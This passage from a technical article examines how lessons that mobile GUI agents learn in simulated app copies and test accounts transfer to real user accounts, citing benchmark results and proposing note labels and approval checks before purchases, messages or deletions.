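A copy can also behave incorrectly, which is worse for an exploring agent than a gap. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Chinese delivery app Meituan. In the real app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves the setting unchanged. In a copy the researchers built with an existing method, the same tap turned quick pay off immediately. A check of the final setting would miss this error, but an agent that learned from the copy might tap once in the real app and leave quick pay on. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because an agent could learn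 to expect a confirmation that the real app doesn't have.

Their own method, Trace2World, combines recordings of people using the real app into one description of the app's behavior, builds the copy from that, and then replays the recorded procedures to find differences. For ten apps, it reproduced 91.1% of 200 recorded procedures correctly at every stage, compared with 59.8% for the best of the other methods. Where the recordings don't show what a button does, the copy includes the button but leaves it inactive. That is safer than guessing, but an explorer would need to be told, or it would wrongly record that the button does nothing.

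### Apps that nobody has rebuilt

Somebody has to learn the real app before an agent can use a copy of it. MobileGym's developers began each copy by exploring the original, noting its functions, its branches and how the Back button behaved. AI coding agents then wrote most of the program, and people compared the result with the original. Wu and colleagues report that an everyday app took three to four person-days and that all 28 apps took about 60. An agent exploring one of these copies can find only what the developers found and chose to include.

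Building a copy doesn't suit a user who wants help with one unfamiliar app. Somebody would have to explore the real service first, with all the risks that the copy was supposed to avoid, and then spend days building an imitation that the app's next update might make obsolete. Trace2World replaces much of the programming but still needs recordings. It used 1,570 of them to build 50 copies, or about 31 per app. Increasing the recordings for ten apps from 100 to 290 nearly doubled the routes that the copies supported, from 270 to 512, so the smaller set had missed many routes.

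General-purpose imitations such as OpenShop avoid this problem because they don't copy any particular shop. An agent can learn from them what shopping apps usually have in common, but not how a specific app differs. An agent that had practised only in OpenShop would look for a cart in Pinduoduo, which doesn't have one.

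## Which lessons from contained exploration hold on the real account

An agent that wrongly expects a cart in Pinduoduo soon finds that there isn't one, but other false lessons are harder to notice. An explorer might learn on a test account that tapping "Start free trial" in the calendar app is free. If the user already had a trial last year, the same button may start a paid subscription, and the agent will still have the tap recorded as free.

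### Five kinds of lesson

Some lessons depend more than others on things that containment changes, such as the account's history, the device and the people who receive messages. The table gives an example of each kind of lesson from the calendar app.

| Kind of lesson | Example | What to expect on the user's account | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and the meaning of controls | The plus button opens a form for a new event | Holds while the app's version stays the same | Reasoned, with some indirect measurements |
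| Step sequences | Tap plus, type a title, tap "Save" | Short ones often hold, long ones often break | Measured, but only inside emulators |
| Facts that depend on the account, region, permissions or version | A free trial is available | Holds if the user's circumstances match | Reasoned |
| Abnormal screens | Logging in never requires a code | Unreliable | Reasoned |
| Real consequences | Guests accept within a minute | Often fails | Reasoned |

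Lessons about menus and controls should carry over best, because the same program draws them in the emulator and on the user's phone. But some of the agent's notes are wrong from the start, and those errors carry over too. Xie and colleagues, who built GUI-explorer, showed models the screens before and after a tap and asked what the tapped element did. GPT-4o got 13.4% wrong, even though an answer needed only half of the expected keywords to pass. At that rate, about 175 of the 1,300 notes that GUI-explorer collected would be wrong, though newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

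A step sequence is more fragile because every step has to work. If each step has a 95% chance of working unchanged on the user's phone, a three-step sequence works 86% of the time and a ten-step sequence only 60%. A sequence also has to start from a particular page. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, users often make requests from a page in the middle of an app, and models that have practised only from the home screen handle these requests poorly.

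Facts that depend on the user's circumstances can be misleading because they were true when the explorer recorded them:

| Depends on | Noted on the test account | Found on the user's account |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | A free trial is available | The trial ended last year |
| Data | New events go into the only calendar | The app asks which of four calendars to use |
| Plan | An event can have five guests | An event can have 100 guests |
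| Region | The price shown is the final price | The app adds tax at checkout |
| Permissions | The guest field suggests nobody | It suggests hundreds of real contacts |
| App version | Sync is under "Settings" | An update moved it to "Account" |

RealMobile, Xiaomi's test on physical phones, has to allow for such differences. One task is to like, favourite and tip a video on the Chinese site Bilibili, where viewers tip with coins. If the account has coins, the agent gets full marks for tipping. If it has none, the agent gets full marks for confirming that it couldn't tip. An agent exploring with a test account that had no coins might conclude that tipping doesn't work.

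Emulators rarely produce captchas, payment checks and similar interruptions, so an explorer often has no notes on them. Xiaomi's rule is to hand control to the user at such screens, and it should carry over to the real account better than any specific lesson. The rule doesn't cover advertisements and unimportant pop-ups, which Xiaomi trained its model to close.

The fifth kind of lesson is hardest to learn in containment, because containment is meant to prevent real consequences. A second test account can show where a guest's reply appears, but the developer decides what the reply is and when it arrives. A real guest may decline, suggest another time, or ask a colleague what the meeting is about. The service's published terms are a better source for fees and refund periods than a trial on a test account.

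### A trained skill on a real phone

Wu and colleagues measured transfer most directly, by training a model in MobileGym's simulated apps and then testing it in the real ones. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempted each of the 160 training tasks eight times from the same saved state, and the training made the actions in the better attempts more likely. The 256 test tasks were separate from the training tasks.

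In simulation, training raised the success rate on the test tasks from 9.4% to 22.2%. Wu and colleagues then sorted the test tasks by how often the model had passed each one in four simulated runs before training and four after:

| Group | Passes before training | Passes after training | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 | 26 |
| Stable pass | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 21 |
| Mid | Any other combination | Any other combination | 20 |
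| Regression | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Stable fail | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 189 |

The first three groups contain 67 tasks. The researchers dropped eight that they couldn't reproduce properly on a real phone. Three would have changed an account irreversibly, and one would have permanently used something up. The other four needed a starting state, such as a meeting history, that the researchers couldn't recreate. The model attempted the remaining 59 on a Redmi Note 12 Turbo, once before and once after training, and people checked the results.

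| Where the 59 tasks ran | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |

The gain on the real phone was 40.7 points, or 95.1% of the 42.8-point gain in simulation. This is good evidence that practice in imitation apps can improve performance in real ones, since the real apps had different content, contacts and layout details. Wu and colleagues present the result as an existence proof rather than a comprehensive study.

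The 95.1% covers only tasks with some success in simulation. Over all 256 tasks, the trained model failed more than three quarters of the time in simulation. As a check, the researchers ran 15 randomly chosen tasks from the stable-fail group on the phone, and the model failed all of them before and after training.

Choosing tasks by their simulated results probably didn't inflate the share of the gain retained on the phone. Some tasks likely entered the uplift group because of lucky runs after training. If the simulated averages come from the same runs, they overstate the simulated gain, which makes the retained share look smaller.

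A bigger weakness is that the phone results come from one run per task on one phone. The model completed 19 of the 59 tasks before training and 43 after. If three of those 43 tasks had failed, the retained share would have dropped to 83%.

Some of what the model learned in training also applied only to the simulator. In MobileGym, a task that asks for information ends with the agent filling in an answer form, which doesn't exist on the real phone. On 12 such tasks from the uplift group, the untrained model scored 2.1% in simulation but 25% on the phone, where it could answer in its own words. After training, it scored 79.2% in simulation and 83.3% on the phone. The gain was therefore 77.1 points in simulation and 58.3 on the phone, about three quarters as much. An explorer can make a similar mistake by recording a feature of the test environment, such as a shortened trial period, as part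 of the app.

When the trained model completed a task that changed something in an app, it also needed more steps on the phone, averaging 12.2 compared with 10.1 in simulation. A step limit based on simulated runs may therefore be too low.

The eight dropped tasks involved account state and irreversible actions, so their absence is a serious gap for exploration. The experiment shows little about lessons that depend on the user's circumstances, and nothing about real fees or other people's reactions.

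It also tested a skill trained into the model, whereas an explorer's notes are statements about one app that the model reads later. In one Reddit task, the community on the real app required a flair, a label for the type of post, before it enabled the "Post" button. The model hadn't seen this rule in training. The untrained model kept tapping the grey button until it reached its limit of 60 steps. The trained model tapped it twice, then noticed the asterisk beside "Add tags & flair", chose a label and published the post, in 22 steps in total. A note saying that "Post" publishes the post wouldn't have helped, and it might have encouraged the agent to keep tapping.

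### What exploration notes add

The evidence on notes is mixed, and most of it comes from agents that explored the same apps in which they were later tested:

| Study | What the agent received | Result | Explored and tested in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Skill files written after exploring | 71.4% success, against 74.7% without them | Yes, on emulators |
| Xie and colleagues | Notes on the tested apps | Performance fell 12.2% when they removed the notes | Yes |
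| Xie and colleagues | Notes from another benchmark's apps | 4.3% better than no notes | No |
| Sun and colleagues | A recording of someone or something exploring the tested app | 30.4% of steps correct, against 15.8% for the best rival | Same apps, but no live app in the test |

Lee and colleagues had an agent explore before the test and write skill files, text instructions it could use during its tasks. They ran three benchmarks with 335 tasks in 29 apps, three times each, using Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average success rate was 74.7% without skill files (standard deviation 0.6 points) and 71.4% with them (standard deviation 3.3 points). The two ranges overlap slightly, so the result doesn't prove that the files did harm. But there is no sign that they helped, since the average was lower on all three benchmarks and the agent needed slightly more steps.

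The move from emulator to real account can't explain this result, because the agent both wrote and used the notes on emulators. The notes may have been poor, or a 2026 model may already know enough about these apps that extra text distracts it. The second explanation would fit the larger gain that Xie and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, an older model, but neither study tested it.

In the most useful comparison for transfer, Xie and colleagues gave their agent notes from AndroidWorld's apps and tested it in SPA-Bench, which uses mostly different, mainstream apps. These notes improved its performance about a third as much as notes from SPA-Bench itself did. Some lessons, such as what a magnifying glass icon means, apparently hold across many apps, but most of the benefit came from knowing the particular app.

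If an agent has already explored a user's calendar app on a test account, the gain on the user's own account would probably lie between these two results, because the app is the same but the account, the data and perhaps the phone are different. This is an estimate, because none of these studies moved notes from a test account to an ordinary user's account.

Sun and colleagues ran a test further from real use. Their GUI-Xplore dataset has recordings of 312 apps, 207 explored by an automated tool and 105 by people. Their system turns a recording into a map of the app's screens, which a language model uses to answer questions. When tested on individual steps, the system chose the right one 30.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the best rival. This test covered 500 operations in 20 apps and excluded any sequence that appeared in the recordings. But the rivals used different underlying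 models, so the exploration may account for only part of the difference.

In a second test, competing video models also received the recordings and answered multiple-choice questions with five options. Sun and colleagues' system scored 68.2% on how to carry out a task, and the best competitor scored 67.0%. On recalling the order of actions in the recording, Sun and colleagues' system scored 24.4%, where guessing would give 20%. These were 2025 systems, but the result suggests that it is better to write down important sequences during exploration than to reconstruct them from a recording afterwards.

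### Replaying recorded actions

Instead of writing notes, an explorer can save its taps and replay them. This saves the model from working out each step again, but it also removes the chance to notice that the screen has changed. *MAS-Bench* compared several kinds of these shortcuts on half of its 139 tasks, using the same agent throughout:

| Shortcuts available | Shortcut calls that ran successfully | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
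|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 43% | 189 s |
| Recording of a whole task | 10% | 34% | 245 s |
| Recording of part of a task | 73% | 43% | 237 s |
| Steps matched to the current screen | 75% | 38% | 216 s |
| Written by the agent Mobile-Agent-E | 71% | 49% | 225 s |
| Written by people | 100% | 52% | 152 s |

Whole-task recordings worked one time in ten, and the agent was slower and less successful with them than without shortcuts. Recordings of part of a task ran far more often, but the agent still took longer and completed no more tasks than it did without shortcuts. The recordings and the tests used the same type of emulator with test accounts, so these failures occurred even without moving a recording to a user's phone.

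Task length matters because each step is another chance to fail. A person needs about 12 steps for an average *MAS-Bench* task. If steps failed independently, a 10% success rate over 12 steps would mean that each step worked about 83% of the time. In live apps, a new advertisement or a different search result can make a step fail.

A failed replay can also do damage. The recordings are mostly taps at fixed coordinates, so if a banner pushes the page down, a tap meant for "Edit" may land on "Delete". This is another reason to limit replays to navigation. A program should also check the screen after each replayed step.

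The shortcuts that people wrote were more reliable because they used more stable parts of each app. Most were deep links, addresses that open a particular page directly, which the researchers found in the app's manifest. The longer scripts located buttons through the interface's structure rather than by position. The researchers tested all 88 shortcuts on at least five versions of each app over six months, and every one kept working. An explorer that finds a deep link to the calendar's sync settings should save it, since it is more likely than a list of taps to keep working after an update.

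Irrelevant shortcuts can also hurt an agent's performance. On 23 tasks that involved several apps, the researchers replaced the useful shortcuts with irrelevant ones. The success rate of GLM-4.5V, one of the stronger models, fell by a relative 7.7%, and that of the small Qwen3-VL-4B fell by two thirds. With so few tasks, one or two failures can change these figures considerably, but the results are a reason to give an agent only the notes that apply to its current app and task.

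Generated tools show a similar loss when used outside the environment where they were tested. Besides skill files, Lee and colleagues had a model write small programs that read or change an app's data directly. When the model tested these programs only against imitation interfaces, 74.9% of the agent's later calls ran without an error on emulators. When it tested them on emulators, in sequences such as creating, reading and deleting an entry, 90.2% did. Overall task success was about the same, at 78.6% and 79.2%. Most of these tools need root access, so they wouldn't work on a user's phone.

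### Labelling a note

When GUI-explorer encounters nearly the same interface element again and the new description is related to the old one, it adds the new description to its existing note. If an app update changes a button's function, the agent could therefore receive both descriptions, with nothing to show which is current.

A more useful note also records where the lesson came from. One about the calendar's invitation form might look like this:

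```
lesson:       "Send" in the invitation form emails the guest
app:          calendar, version 4.2
learned on:   emulator, 1 December 2026
account:      test account, 3 weeks old, free plan, 1 calendar
region:       United Kingdom
permissions:  contacts off
effect:       email arrived in the second test account's inbox
not tried:    a guest outside the test accounts
```

The app's name matters because different apps can have nearly identical screens and icons. Xiaomi labelled each screenshot in its everyday-task training data with the app that was open, because without the label a model can transfer an action to the wrong app. A program can get the app's name over adb, so the model doesn't have to recognize it.

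The line about the effect should state how the explorer knows what happened. Four labels are enough for most purposes:

| Label | How the explorer knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seen at the destination | It checked the server, a second account or another device | The invitation arrived in the second account's inbox |
| Seen on the screen | The app displayed a result | A message said "Sync complete" |
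| Seen in a simulated copy | An imitation of the app behaved this way | The imitation bank showed a completed transfer |
| Inferred | It read a button's label or a help page | "Delete account" presumably deletes the account |

Anything below the first label is weak support for an action the user can't reverse. A "Sync complete" message shows that the app finished something, but not which calendar it uploaded or who can see it.

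The explorer can also learn which facts depend on the account by repeating a trial on a second test account that differs in one respect. If an event allows five guests on the free plan and 100 on the paid plan, the note should give both numbers and the plan for each. Repeating every trial would double the work, so it makes sense to repeat only those whose goals end in a purchase, a message or a deletion. If that is 30 of 200 trials, and each takes four minutes, the repeats add two hours.

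### Rechecking on the user's account

Before relying on a note, the agent needs to check it against the account it is about to change:

1. **Compare the conditions.** The agent checks the installed version, the plan, the region and the permissions against the note. If the version differs, it treats the note as a hint. If an account condition differs, it assumes that any limits, prices and offers in the note may be wrong.
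2. **Look without changing anything.** It opens the relevant menus and confirms that the controls are where the note places them. It should leave private messages closed, because opening one can mark it as read.
3. **Stop before the irreversible step.** It reads the final screen and compares the recipient, the amount, the renewal date and the button's wording with the note.
4. **Ask the user.** If anything differs, or if the explorer never saw the effect at its destination, the agent describes what it expects to happen and waits for approval. Purchases and messages to other people need the user's consent even when everything matches, unless the user has already approved that exact action.
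5. **Check the result.** Afterwards, the agent confirms the effect and updates the note. If other people will use the notes, it leaves out the user's names, addresses and account details.

The program that relays the agent's taps should enforce the third step, because models don't stop reliably on their own. In 16 RealMobile tasks, including one to delete the user's Weibo account, the agent should refuse a risky operation or recognize that the request is impossible. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro, completed 62.5% of these tasks.

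On a test account, the explorer can safely find out which buttons send, buy or delete something, and the program can then block those buttons on the user's account until someone approves. It should also block any button the explorer left no note on, unless the button clearly only navigates. Blocking a harmless button makes the user answer an unnecessary question, but letting a purchase through may cost money.

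In the free-trial example, the note would record that the test account was three weeks old and had never had a trial. On the user's account, the button might still be labeled "Start free trial", but the final screen would show a charge of $12 today. The amount wouldn't match the note, so the program would block the tap and the agent would ask the user whether they want to pay.
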